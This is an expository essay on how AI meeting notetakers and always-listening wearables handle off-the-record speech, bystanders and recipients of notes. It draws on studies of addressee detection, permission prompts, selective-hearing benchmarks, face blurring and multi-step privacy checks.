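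Minute-takers already note when people leave, and Ombudsman Ontario's list of what a closed-meeting record should contain includes the times when anyone leaves or arrives. Sometimes a person leaves so that others can talk freely, as when a director with a conflict of interest steps out. An AI pendant in a meeting room has no call log to show who has left, and it might pick up only the sounds of a chair moving and a door.

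The end of a meeting is harder to detect if nobody announces it. Kim and Rudin (2013), in *Learning About Meetings*, found tentative evidence that software can detect a key decision from the types of utterance around it, such as proposals or questions. When the decision was made, the time already spent helped predict how much of the meeting remained. An assistant might use such a forecast to infer that the end is near, but could not tell from it whether people have finished their business and started to gossip.

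A change of topic is even weaker evidence that speech is off the record. *Walking through Discussions* (2026) describes a system that analyzes students' group discussions as they happen. In one case, it flagged several opinions as off topic, with keywords such as "acceptance rate" and "review standards". The students had strayed from their task, but those words don't suggest that they wanted privacy.

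*Where's the "Party" in "Multi-Party"?*, a 2006 analysis of small-group conversation, suggests that software could identify possible asides by looking for quiet speech that overlaps with someone else's turn. A name at the start of a turn may show whom the speaker is addressing, and shared laughter suggests that people are in the same conversation. These were proposals for designers, and each sign can have other causes. For example, a speaker may sound quiet because they are sitting far from the microphone.

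*An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could identify whom a remark was for. The model was given conversations among three people and asked to name the person addressed or answer that there was none in particular. It could recognize a question explicitly directed at one person, but in other examples it answered that nobody in particular was being addressed when someone was. An assistant that made this mistake would treat a private aside as a remark to the whole room.

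*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was 80.9% accurate on three-person conversations. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 80.6%. Accuracy fell to 75.2% when GPT-4o also received estimates of where people were looking. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Later work suggests that extra sensors may not help much. In *BEARING* (2026), models given only the transcript came within about a point of those with richer input at identifying the addressee. The direction of a voice helps identify the speaker, but seating positions don't show whether a remark is meant for one person or everyone. Training a small model on 4,000 labelled utterances from other recording sites raised its accuracy by 7.4 points, but only to the level of a larger model without that training.

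Whether someone is being addressed may not have a yes-or-no answer. *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree. A remark to one colleague that the speaker is happy for others to overhear falls somewhere in the middle.

A notetaker also has to decide whether to capture sound before later conversation can clarify it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) gave both models and people only the past and current conversation, as a live system would have. A notetaker that writes its summary afterwards can also use later sentences, which may explain earlier ones.

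An assistant that only listens will miss some of the cues that may make speech sensitive. In their 2018 slides, *Studying User Expectations about Data Collection and Use by In-Home Smart Devices*, Bernd, Egelman and colleagues asked whether keywords, tone or body language make a conversation sensitive. Audio doesn't capture body language, and a plain transcript also loses tone. Nor can an assistant tell from a speaker's voice that she is a lawyer. A calendar or staff directory could identify her as one, but wouldn't show whether she is giving legal advice or making small talk. For board meetings, Clifford Chance leaves this judgment to a person, who should have the authority to switch the tool off if a sensitive legal matter comes up unexpectedly.

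### A labelled transcript

Suppose a furniture company holds a meeting to plan the opening of a warehouse. Mara chairs the meeting, Joel runs finance, Priya is the company's lawyer and Tom manages the warehouse staff. Lena, from a shelving supplier, leaves the call after line 3. The notetaker normally emails its notes to the operations team and to every guest.

"Keep" means a remark may appear in those notes with the speaker's name. "Restrict" means it goes into a separate record with limited access and a stated purpose. "Drop" means the assistant deletes it.

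| Line | Remark | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara: "We open on March 9. Tom will redo the schedule." | Keep | A decision, and a task that needs an owner |
| 2 | Tom: "Sorry, that's my dog. One second." | Drop | An aside with no bearing on the business |
| 3 | Lena: "We can deliver the shelving by March 2." | Keep | The team will rely on this promise and needs to know who made it |
| 4 | Joel: "We could pay 40,000, but let's offer her 34,000." | Restrict | Colleagues need the figures, but Lena is on the mailing list |
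| 5 | Priya: "My advice is that we can leave the old lease without a penalty." | Restrict | Legal advice, which belongs in a separate record |
| 6 | Tom: "Keep my name out of this, but the night shift is skipping its forklift checks." | Keep without a name | Managers must act on the content, and Tom asked only for anonymity |
| 7 | Joel: "Off the record, we could backdate those checks before the audit." | Restrict | A proposal to falsify safety records, which Joel's request should not erase |
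| 8 | Mara: "I'm only thinking aloud, but what if we closed the old site?" | Disputed: drop or restrict | An untested idea, but one with serious consequences for staff |
| 9 | Priya, quietly to Mara: "You look exhausted. Are you all right?" | Drop | A personal question to one person |
| 10 | Tom, after Mara closes the meeting: "I still think March 9 is too early." | Disputed: keep or drop | Said after the end, but relevant to the main decision |

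The Australian guidance supports dropping line 8. If the notes included it, employees at the old site might panic over an idea that nobody else supported. But if the company does close the site, those employees may want to know when management first considered closing it. A restricted record would preserve the remark without spreading it, though Mara might then stop thinking aloud.

Line 10 comes after the formal end, and Tom did not ask anyone to note his dissent, which favors leaving it out. But he manages the warehouse staff, and if the opening goes badly, his warning will matter to him as much as to anyone. The assistant could settle this by asking Tom. Asking Mara about line 8 would work less well, because she has more to lose from a record than the employees do.

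Leaving Tom's name out of line 6 may do little to protect him, because he is the person most likely to know about the forklifts and readers will probably guess it was him. The notes could instead assign someone to review safety checks on all shifts, which would give managers what they need and point less clearly to him.

An assistant could label most of these lines from the words alone. For line 4, it would also need the call log, which shows that Lena has left, and the mailing list, which still includes her. For line 9, it would need the sound of Priya's voice or some other sign that she was speaking only to Mara.

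### Who may declare speech off the record

Existing conventions rarely let one person decide for everyone whether speech is on the record. A journalist's source can ask to go off the record, but the reporter has to agree. A board or association usually needs a motion and a majority vote to enter a closed session, according to Civility.co's guide to parliamentary procedure.

A notetaker could require more agreement for some restrictions than for others. If Tom wants his name removed from his own remark, his colleagues usually lose little, so his request alone should normally be enough. Deleting ten minutes of discussion removes a record that others may need, so it seems to require their agreement. But when a manager tells an employee that a conversation is off the record, the employee may not feel free to object, even if only the manager benefits.

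People may also disagree without realizing it. Malkin, Wijesekera and colleagues asked in *Use Case*, a 2018 note on always-listening assistants, whether one conversation can belong to two contexts at once and whether its participants can have different expectations. Line 9 could be such a case if Mara takes Priya's question as friendly concern but Priya means to ask whether Mara is fit to run the project.

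An agreement may not bind people who were not part of it. Poynter (2018) defended the Axios reporter Jonathan Swan, who had reported off-the-record remarks from a room he was not in. Swan had made no promise, so he was free to report what his sources told him. Someone who receives a transcript by email is in a similar position. A restriction agreed aloud has to be written into the notes, or the next reader will not know about it.

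The World Health Organization avoids the problem by allowing an outside host's AI notetaker in a meeting only if staff treat everything they share as public, according to *External facing* (Pujari, 2026), an entry in the organization's AI guidance. Hosts cannot use their tool in confidential meetings.

### Requests after the fact

Penenberg tells student journalists that a source cannot say something and then declare it off the record. But he suggests giving some leeway to people with little experience of reporters. Most people in meetings are more like those inexperienced sources than like a press secretary, so an assistant should probably let them take remarks off the record afterward more readily than a newspaper would.

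Board minutes remain a draft until the board approves them, and participants can correct errors until then. ICSA does not allow "rewriting of history", however. For example, a director who stayed silent cannot add a dissent later, although she can raise it as new business at the next meeting. By the same reasoning, Tom could ask to remove a careless joke, but Lena could not withdraw her delivery date after the team had relied on it.

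The procedure works only if there is time to use it. Organizations that responded to ICSA's consultation circulated their draft minutes between two days and a week after the meeting, often once the chair had reviewed them. A notetaker that emails everyone as soon as the call ends removes that interval.

### When accountability outweighs the request

The case for overriding a request for secrecy is clearest when the speech concerns public business. The Illinois General Assembly's *Open Meetings Act* requires exceptions to openness to be read narrowly. Recordings make such rules enforceable. Doppler Online's *Ontario Ombudsman finds Lake of Bays council contravened closed session rules* reports that the ombudsman reviewed the recording and minutes of a September 2024 closed session and found that most of the discussion could properly take place in private, but a small portion could not.

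A request for confidentiality also carries less weight when it concerns fraud or harassment, but it matters who makes it. An employee who reports harassment may ask for confidentiality to avoid retaliation, and an assistant should respect that as far as possible. The harasser might make the same request in the same words, but it deserves much less weight because it would protect him from the people he harmed.

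An assistant may also mistake a joke or a hypothetical for a confession. If Joel was being sarcastic in line 7, sending his remark straight to the auditor would harm him for no reason. Restricting access to the remark lets a person hear it in context before deciding whether to share it, as long as Joel does not control that access.

But the same argument could justify recording everything, since any conversation might contain evidence of wrongdoing. Mallesons' *All above board*, a law firm's guidance for boards, also warns that recording can inhibit candor. A council accepts that risk because it acts for people who cannot be in the room. Two colleagues at lunch have no comparable duty, and the chance that one of them will admit to fraud is a poor reason to record them. Tom and Priya could still have reported what Joel said if no notetaker had been running.

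## Deciding when to record and whose speech to keep

The labels in the warehouse example apply to remarks the notetaker has already recorded. An assistant could protect some speech better by never recording it. It would need a rule for when to start and stop recording, and a way to ignore people outside the user's conversation.

### Wake words, buttons and continuous listening

A smart speaker waits for a wake word such as "Alexa" and records the request that follows. Its microphone has to stay on to detect the word, so the wake word limits what the device keeps and sends but not what it picks up. This worried young people in the focus groups for *Convenience vs. Control* (2026). One said that voice assistants are "always listening in order to be voice activated", and others suspected that the devices might also record ordinary conversation. They had some reason to suspect this, because voice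 assistants regularly activate by accident and Meta's glasses recorded conversations without the wake phrase.

With a button, users choose when recording starts. In *Overhearing LLM Agents*, a survey of AI systems that listen to people's conversations and offer help without joining in, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025) cite an experiment in which a button led to one-fifth as many activations as continuous listening. But a user may not press the button until after the remark that mattered. The survey suggests keeping a rolling buffer of recent audio, much as the Apple Watch's Live Rewind does.

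Other products, such as Siri Recap, can listen all day. Amazon's Bee bracelet can also capture all of its wearer's conversations, according to Hindustan Times' *Your Apple Watch Can Listen In on Conversations* (2026). At the end of each day, Bee uses the transcripts to write a summary and suggest tasks.

In *VisionClaw*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to an AI agent that can shop, send email and control household devices. The system streams audio and about one video frame per second to Google's Gemini model in the cloud. Four of the researchers used it in their daily lives for a total of 25.8 hours and made 555 spoken requests, about one every three minutes. The glasses are designed to keep streaming between requests, when they may pick up other people's speech. The researchers say that combining continuous capture with autonomous action is a privacy risk.

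### Sessions with a clear start and end

Some designers let the user switch on a listening session for one task. *The Pen* (Tussa and Heredia, 2026) describes a device with a microphone and camera that sits behind the ear like a pencil. Putting it on is meant to start a session, and taking it off ends it. During the session, the user presses the device to take a photo or holds it down to ask a question, and it vibrates in response.

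Six people tried the device while reading or brainstorming at a whiteboard, in sessions of 12 to 30 minutes. They consistently understood that taking it off ended the session, but were less clear about when it started. One participant felt that the session began only with a press of the device. Tussa and Heredia concluded that wearing a device is not a sufficient signal and that users also need an explicit action and some feedback.

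Bystanders cannot feel a vibration, so they would probably be even less sure when a session had started, though the researchers did not study them. They can see the device go into a pocket, which is easier to interpret than a setting in an app, but this is reassuring only if removing the device switches off the microphone.

Participants liked choosing when to use the device, but some also wanted it to offer help without being asked. It would then have to listen between requests, so it would record continuously throughout the session. Sessions can also run too long. The notetaker on Alex Bilzerian's investor call had a clear start, but it kept recording after the meeting he attended ended.

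### Asking permission during a conversation

*Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, 2022) tested an assistant that listens continuously but asks before it uses what it hears. The researchers recruited 23 pairs of people in the United States, mostly couples and relatives, through Craigslist advertisements. Each pair talked on a video call about cooking dinner, their weekend plans and a vacation, while a screen showed suggestions such as recipes or weather forecasts. A researcher simulated the assistant by listening to the conversation and updating the screen by hand, usually 5 to 25 seconds later.

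Each pair tried three kinds of permission:

- The assistant asked every time an app wanted to use something they had said.
- The assistant also offered lasting rules, such as always letting the weather app use locations.
- The assistant asked once or twice per app and then stopped, as if it had learned the pair's preferences.

Everyone found the constant requests annoying. A slight majority preferred the learning version to the rules, partly because the rules gave them four options to read each time. Nearly half found the rules confusing, and some could not tell whether "always allow" applied to the app or to the words they had just spoken. People who preferred the rules did not want software to decide for them.

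The researchers also included apps that misbehaved. For example, while a pair discussed dinner, a bedtime story app might ask for the last thing they had said. Participants refused most of these requests. They allowed fewer than a quarter, and did so mainly because they were not paying attention or had become used to agreeing. Most participants thought the requests were glitches rather than attempts to collect data.

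Many participants said they would prefer a fourth design, which they had not tried. It would approve every request automatically and let them review the decisions later. But only a minority had opened the review screen during the test, so most bad requests would probably go unnoticed under this design.

These permissions control which apps can use speech, not whether the assistant captures it. The researchers assumed the company running the assistant could be trusted with all the audio. In their proposed system, each app would also hear everything, but inside a sandbox, a sealed environment without free internet access. If someone asked whether it was warm in Hawaii, the weather app could request permission to send out only the word "Hawaii". Participants did not fully trust this protection. When the researchers asked about reading a credit card number aloud, only one person thought permissions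 alone would be enough. Others said they would leave the room or unplug the device.

The paper's results section reports that constant listening did not bother participants on the whole, but its recommendations state that most were uncomfortable with it. Zhu and Callison-Burch cite a 2019 survey by Tabassum and colleagues in which fewer than half of respondents would have been comfortable with recording by an always-listening device. People who volunteer for a recorded study are likely to be more relaxed about recording than average. Both members of each pair also knew the assistant was there, but a visitor to their home might not.

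Malkin and colleagues recommended sessions, in which users would switch on continuous listening for a particular conversation. The assistant would approve routine requests without interrupting, and users could review them afterward, but it would still ask before doing anything with consequences, such as buying a ticket. Since five participants admitted they would forget to turn listening off, sessions should probably also end automatically.

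### Pausing by place, topic or speaker

An assistant could also pause without being told. Place is the simplest trigger, because a phone or watch can usually detect its location. In *Mind the Gap*, a study of camera glasses in China, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked ten researchers and designers and ten users of such glasses to rate 12 privacy technologies. Geofencing, which disables recording in sensitive places, scored highest for privacy protection, averaging 6.8 out of 7 among the researchers and designers and 6.0 among the users. But it may be hard to build, because GPS cannot distinguish between floors of a building. Some participants also thought mandatory restrictions would severely limit the product.

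Pausing by topic is harder. Participants in the permission study suggested lists of banned words such as "tax" and "cash", and the researchers recommended blocking financial information and other widely recognized sensitive topics by default. They expected credit card numbers to be much easier to detect than gossip. But in their 2018 note on passive listening, Malkin and colleagues argued that no conversation can simply be labeled private, because the same conversation may be appropriate for one app and not for another. A filter that blocked all medical talk would make a clinical scribe useless, for example, so a topic filter needs exceptions for particular settings.

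An assistant has to recognize voices to pause recording based on who is speaking, a feature that more than half of the pairs in the permission study asked for without prompting. To protect privacy, Apple decided not to train Siri Recap on the wearer's voice. In *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, Tangermann (2026) relays a reviewer's complaint that Siri therefore struggles to tell when the wearer is in a conversation. Siri summarized TikTok videos she was watching as if they were part of her life. Apple holds less data about the wearer as a result of its choice, but that choice may also be one reason the watch captured the barista's conversations with her customers.

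The opposite approach is to recognize people who do not want their speech transcribed. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (Su, Yan and Le, 2026) presents an add-on for transcription software that does this during a meeting by comparing each moment of audio with short voice samples from the people who have opted out. When it finds a match, it suppresses the signal that carries the words but keeps the one that identifies the speaker. The transcript can then show that someone spoke for five seconds without showing what they said.

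The add-on reduced leakage, but much of the opted-out speakers' speech still appeared in the transcripts. The share of their words that appeared fell from 72.3% to 48.2% in English meetings, and the share of characters fell from 73.6% to 27.3% in Mandarin meetings. In English, 48.1% of the words they spoke while nobody else was talking still appeared, so overlapping speech was only part of the problem. The error rate for everyone else rose slightly, from 48.9% to 50.1% in English and from 49.1% to 51.4% in Mandarin. Those rates were already high, partly because the English recordings came from a single distant microphone.

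The system also needs voice samples from the people who want to opt out. The researchers used five per person, each lasting 3 to 8 seconds. A colleague might agree to hand over this biometric data to avoid being transcribed, but a stranger in a café has no opportunity to do so.

Voice assistants can also try to detect whether a person is speaking to the device. According to *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), this lets less background speech through, but it does not show who is speaking or whether that person is allowed to give the assistant orders. This detection is of little use to a notetaker, since people in a meeting mostly speak to each other.

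### Hearing speech in order to discard it

Software that filters speech by topic or speaker has to process each remark before it can tell whether to keep it. Designers can reduce the resulting privacy risk by having the software decide quickly and on the user's own device.

A short buffer limits how much unfiltered speech a thief or a software fault could expose. If the assistant checks each remark within 15 seconds and deletes what it should not keep, only those 15 seconds are at risk at any moment. But a short buffer also makes mistakes more likely, because the assistant must decide what to keep before it hears a later sentence that may reveal the previous minute was confidential.

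Processing sound on the device keeps it away from the manufacturer's servers. *From Sound to Occupancy* (2026) describes an extreme version, a sensor that detects whether people are in a room. Every second, it converts the sound into a set of numbers and sends only those to a server, without storing the audio. The researchers tested whether an attacker could use the numbers to reconstruct speech or identify the speaker. They gave no formal guarantee, and they did not consider attacks on the sensor itself, which has access to the raw audio. A notetaker cannot discard this much because it needs the words.

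A sensor other than the microphone can sometimes control when a device records. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes MeMic, a wearable that records only when its wearer speaks. It has to touch a part of the body that vibrates with speech, such as the neck. In a study based on videos, 150 people preferred MeMic to continuous recording on some measures of privacy and social discomfort. It can still pick up a bystander who talks at the same time as the wearer. It would also miss much of what other people say in a meeting, so it suits personal memos better than minutes.

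### A threshold for keeping an utterance

An assistant will often be unsure whether a remark is on the record. Suppose that keeping an on-record utterance is worth B, keeping an off-record one costs H, and dropping either is worth nothing. If the probability that the utterance is on the record is p, the expected value of keeping it is

pB − (1 − p)H.

This is positive when p is greater than H/(B + H), so the assistant should keep the utterance only when p is above that threshold. If H is nine times B, the threshold is 0.9.

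Suppose a meeting contains 1,000 utterances, 50 of them off the record. A detector catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly drops 5% of the rest. The assistant then keeps 5 off-the-record utterances and drops about 48 that it should have kept. These numbers are illustrative.

The result depends heavily on the setting. The table compares the detector with two simpler policies, first in this meeting and then in a café where half the utterances are off the record. Each figure is the loss compared with perfect sorting, with H again nine times B.

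| Setting | Keep everything | Keep nothing | Use the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting, 50 of 1,000 off the record | 450B | 950B | 92.5B |
| Café, 500 of 1,000 off the record | 4,500B | 500B | 475B |

In the meeting, the detector is far better than either alternative. Without it, the assistant should keep everything, because 95% of the utterances are on the record, which is above the 90% threshold. In the café, the same detector is barely better than leaving the microphone off. It wrongly keeps 50 utterances, and the harm from these cancels out nearly all the benefit of the 475 it rightly keeps. A company that tested its filter only in meetings could badly overestimate how well it would work on a pendant.

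The detector's mistakes may also be hard to notice. In the meeting, slightly more than half of the speech it dropped was fine to keep. Users who found these gaps in their notes might turn the filter off, but people whose private remarks it failed to drop might never learn that those remarks were kept.

The formula simplifies the decision. H is not the same for every remark, since a comment about a barking dog matters less than a colleague's diagnosis. The model's probabilities also have to be accurate. If only 80% of the remarks it rates at 0.9 are on the record, the assistant will keep too many. And the assistant may have better options than keeping or dropping a remark, such as restricting access to it or asking the speaker.

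A more serious objection is that B and H often fall on different people, since the user gets the notes while a bystander is exposed. Adding the two together would let a large enough convenience for the user justify recording a stranger's phone call. Contextual integrity makes this harder to justify because it requires first checking whether the flow fits the norms of the setting. The threshold is therefore best used when the norm is clear but the assistant is unsure which remarks it covers.

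### Attending to one speaker

*Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SH-Bench, a test for audio LLMs, which are language models that accept sound as input. It tests whether a model can answer questions about one person's speech while refusing questions about someone in the background.

The test uses 200 recordings, each with a main speaker and a bystander. Most are about two minutes long. For half of them, pairs of paid volunteers read scripts set in coffee shops, gyms, shared living areas, public transit and waiting rooms. The bystander's script often contained sensitive material, such as remarks about health. The researchers made the other half by mixing voices from a public collection of meeting recordings, with the bystander 10 decibels quieter than the main speaker.

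Each recording comes with ten multiple-choice questions, five about each speaker. Every question has five options, one of which is a version of "I don't know". In general mode, the model should answer every question correctly. In selective mode, the researchers describe the main speaker and tell the model to listen only to that person, so it should choose "I don't know" for every question about the bystander.

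This produces four accuracy figures, one for each speaker in each mode. The overall score, selective efficacy, is their harmonic mean (4 divided by the sum of 1/accuracy for the four figures). A harmonic mean falls sharply if any one figure is low, so a model cannot score well just by refusing to answer. For example, Llama-Omni 2 gave the right response to 87.0% of the bystander questions in selective mode but answered only 32.9% of the questions about the main speaker correctly, and its selective efficacy was 34.0%.

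| System | Main speaker, general | Main speaker, selective | Bystander, general | Bystander, selective | Selective efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice separation, transcription and GPT-4o | 96.7% | 97.2% | 50.7% | 49.1% | 65.9% |
| Llama-Omni 2 14B | 95.7% | 32.9% | 15.3% | 87.0% | 34.0% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 96.9% | 96.3% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 97.0% | 65.5% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
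| Qwen-2.5-Omni 7B | 96.0% | 95.5% | 48.2% | 47.6% | 63.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni 7B, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.7% | 82.0% | 93.8% | 90.2% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 94.2% | 93.7% | 54.7% | 31.5% | 56.1% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, fine-tuned | 97.4% | 94.3% | 81.0% | 96.1% | 91.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score of the models without special training, but it tried to answer about four in ten questions about the bystander after being told to ignore that person. When the researchers left out the description of the main speaker, it tried to answer more than half. Google has since released newer models, so these figures do not describe its current ones. Separating the voices before transcription did not solve the problem either.

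The researchers then trained two small open models with a method they call bystander privacy fine-tuning. They mixed another 3,768 recordings and wrote about 75,000 questions, half of them about the bystander. Each question came with two instructions, one to answer normally and one to refuse if the question concerned the bystander. They adjusted only the language model, not the parts that process sound.

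The training raised Step-Audio-2-mini's selective efficacy from 56.1% to 91.7%. It also carried over to open-ended questions, where the model refused 96% of questions about the bystander, up from 48%, but only 1% of questions about the main speaker.

However, a model that refuses to answer may still have the information. When the researchers removed the "I don't know" option, the fine-tuned Qwen model answered 55.4% of the bystander questions correctly in selective mode, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Step-Audio-2-mini protected bystanders much better, with only 28.0% answered correctly. A company that relied on this method would still have to protect the audio itself.

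Fine-tuning also made the models better at understanding bystanders in general mode. Step-Audio-2-mini's accuracy on questions about bystanders' speech rose from 54.7% to 81.0%. Selective efficacy counts this as an improvement, which makes sense as a check that a model that withholds background speech can understand it. But the bystander's protection then depends on an instruction that somebody else writes, and without it the fine-tuned model can reveal more of what the bystander said than the original could.

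Selective hearing suits a pendant in a café much better than a notetaker in a meeting. Each test recording has only one main speaker, and Zhan and colleagues warn that their fine-tuned models may fail with more. In the warehouse meeting, Mara, Joel, Priya and Tom would all be main speakers. Sorting by speaker also wouldn't help with Joel's comment about the price, because he is a full participant and only that remark needs restricting.

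### Wearers and bystanders of camera glasses

Bystanders and the people who record them may disagree about what is acceptable. Before the interviews on privacy technologies, Wang and colleagues surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 people who answered as bystanders. Both groups considered the same six settings: a street, a shopping mall, a meeting room, a hospital, a private party and a gym.

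Bystanders' privacy concern averaged 5.07 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.59 among wearers. Wearers rated recording as more reasonable than not in every setting, even among strangers in a gym, where the average was 4.17. Bystanders were most concerned about the gym, where the gaps between the protection they wanted and what wearers would provide were also largest. These gaps included 1.04 points on telling bystanders how footage would be shared and 0.81 points on asking for consent beforehand.

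Depending on the situation, between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would do something about the recording. The most common response was to avoid the camera, and between 26% and 51% would ask the wearer to stop. In professional settings, 35% would accept it, compared with 10% to 15% elsewhere. The researchers suggest that workplace relationships may discourage people from objecting, in which case silence in a meeting is weak evidence of consent.

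These are predictions about hypothetical situations, and people may act differently when they meet someone wearing the glasses. Wearers came mainly from enthusiast groups and brand communities, and bystanders from university mailing lists, so part of the gap between them may reflect their attitudes to technology rather than their roles. The survey also focused on cameras. A person can turn away from a camera, but would have to stop talking or leave to avoid a microphone.

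Companies have a commercial reason to take these concerns seriously. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reports that privacy fears could slow the adoption of AI devices.

### Indicator lights and face blurring

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a small light that comes on during recording. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers considered such lights sufficient. Others said the lights were too small, were invisible in bright surroundings, had a meaning people didn't know, or could be covered by the wearer. One interviewee said two millimeters of tape would be enough to cover the light. Gao and colleagues describe a two-week diary study in which 15 wearers reported similar problems and felt left to explain the glasses to other people.

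A sound would be harder to miss, and 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers in the survey supported one. But one interviewee called spoken announcements awkward. Another participant questioned the value of any signal, because knowing about a recording does not let a bystander stop it.

Technologies that do give bystanders this power tend to require a lot of effort from them. The interviewees rated a system that sends permission requests to bystanders' phones highly for privacy, but users gave it only 2.6 out of 7 for convenience. A wearer at a tourist site might have to wait for a hundred replies. None of the users chose hand gestures for public places, and one objected that gestures shift the burden from the person recording to the person being recorded.

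Face blurring protects bystanders without requiring them to do anything. BystandAR, one of the systems in the survey by Gao and colleagues, uses the wearer's gaze and voice to identify their conversation partners, and masks everyone else. In a test with 16 people, it masked 98.14% of bystanders and left 96.27% of conversation partners visible. It worked less well when people moved quickly. It is also designed to leave conversation partners visible, although someone who is happy to talk may not want to be filmed.

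SITARA blurs every face by default and restores one only with that person's consent. On a small computer standing in for the glasses, protecting a 10-second clip took 13.69 seconds and used 1.68 times as much energy as normal recording. With restoration included, the process took 22.88 seconds and used 2.8 times the energy. This energy use would be a problem for current glasses, since one user Wang and colleagues interviewed could record only four ten-minute videos on a charge.

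A related study, *See Me If You Can*, asked nine wearers and nine bystanders about blurring faces by default. Blurring could reassure bystanders but frustrate wearers, and people's willingness to be unblurred depended on who was asking and why. Blurring also doesn't affect sound, so a video that hides the barista's face could still include everything she said about her customers' holiday plans.

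## Deciding who may receive what was said

An assistant that decides to keep a remark must still decide who may receive it. Mara, who chaired the warehouse meeting, might be happy for the notetaker to keep every word, but emailing the notes could do harm, because Lena, the supplier, would learn how much Joel is willing to pay. The recipient is one of the five parameters of an information flow, and it was at least partly wrong in all five workplace cases in the table of errors.

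An assistant also shares information when it uses something it heard months ago to answer a question or draft an email. The remark reaches a new audience, and by then everyone may have forgotten the terms on which the speaker made it.

### Items multiplied by recipients

Suppose the notes of a meeting contain 6 items and go to 8 people. Each item has to be appropriate for each person, so the assistant makes 48 judgments. With K items and N recipients, it makes K × N. If it wrongly approves a pair with probability e, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

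1 − (1 − e)^(K × N).

With an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one error in 48 judgments is 1 − 0.99^48, or about 38%. To bring that chance below 5%, the assistant would need an error rate of about 0.1% or lower. Adding two people to the mailing list adds 12 judgments and raises the chance from 38% to 45%.

These figures are too pessimistic for most meetings because they are calculated as if every pair could be a leak. Some facts can be shared with anyone, such as the warehouse's opening on March 9. If only 10 of the 48 pairs are off limits, the chance of a leak falls to about 10%.

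The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because an assistant that fails to recognize a diagnosis as confidential will probably send it to all eight people. If it made one judgment per item and applied it to everyone, the chance of a leak would be only about 6%, but any leak would reach all eight.

If everyone gets the same notes by email, each item has to suit the reader with the least right to see it, so including Lena would keep Joel's figures from the operations team. Separate notes for each reader solve this problem, but the assistant then has to get all 48 judgments right, and readers can forward their copies. It is safer to reduce the number of judgments. Notes that go only to the host, as Zoom's summaries did by default, need just 6. A fixed rule that keeps outside guests off the mailing list also means the model doesn't have to judge what they may see.

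### Early tests with meeting summaries

ConfAIde, a privacy benchmark from 2023, includes a task that closely resembles a notetaker's. As *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes it, three people discuss a secret about a colleague and also share information meant for everyone. The colleague then joins the meeting, and nobody repeats what was said before. The model has to write a summary that includes the public information but not the secret, so it can fail by leaking or by leaving out too much. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time on ConfAIde.

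*CI-Bench* (Cheng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) separately tested the skills needed to decide whether to share information. Its 44,100 test cases were generated from synthetic dialogues and emails in eight domains, including healthcare and finance. Some questions asked the model to identify one parameter of an information flow. Google's Gemini 1.0 models were good at recognizing the type of information and what the user wanted to do, but consistently worse at identifying the recipient. A model with this weakness could recognize a diagnosis as medical information and still send it to the wrong person. The models judged appropriateness much better when they had clear guidelines.

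GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 are several generations old, so a current assistant may make these mistakes far less often.

### Splitting the judgment among several model calls

A model that writes a summary in one step has to follow the conversation and decide what is confidential while composing the text. Li and colleagues split this work across up to three model calls. In the three-call version, an extractor lists the events in the meeting, a checker marks each event as public or private, and an executor writes the summary.

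The researchers gave the executor either all of the checker's output, with the private parts labeled, or only the public parts. They tested each version with and without the original transcript. The table shows the version with the lowest combined error for each model, alongside two single-call methods.

| Model and method | Leaked the secret | Omitted public information | Made either error |
|---|---|---|---|
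| GPT-4o, one call | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o, one call with step-by-step reasoning | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o, three calls, private parts labeled, no transcript | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one call | 29.5% | 23.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one call with step-by-step reasoning | 3.0% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three calls, public parts only, with transcript | 3.0% | 19.5% | 20.5% |

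Prompting for step-by-step reasoning in a single call nearly eliminated leaks, but GPT-4o then left out public information in about a third of cases. Dividing the work across several calls gave a better balance between preventing leaks and keeping public information. The researchers' main reported result, an 18-point fall in GPT-4o's leaks, comes from yet another version, which leaked in 5.0% of cases and omitted public information in 20.0%.

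Hiding the private parts from the executor works only if the checker labels them correctly. When GPT-4o's executor had no transcript and received only the parts marked public, it leaked 15.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% when it received everything with labels. Presumably the checker had marked some private information as public, and the executor had no label indicating otherwise.

The improvement for Llama is large enough to be convincing. The evidence for GPT-4o is weaker because the margins of error on the combined rates overlap, and the researchers chose the best of eight versions using the same task they used to report its score. The paper also gives two different figures for the same GPT-4o comparison in different tables, so small differences between versions mean little. Better evidence comes from PrivacyLens, a second benchmark, in which models write messages on a user's behalf.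 Using three calls on this benchmark improved privacy by 15 to 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while average helpfulness fell only from 2.56 to 2.53 out of 3.

Extra calls take time and money, and the delay matters most for an assistant that has to respond during a live meeting. Li and colleagues also note that developers have to write the checker's rules by hand for each field, since different information is confidential in medicine and finance.

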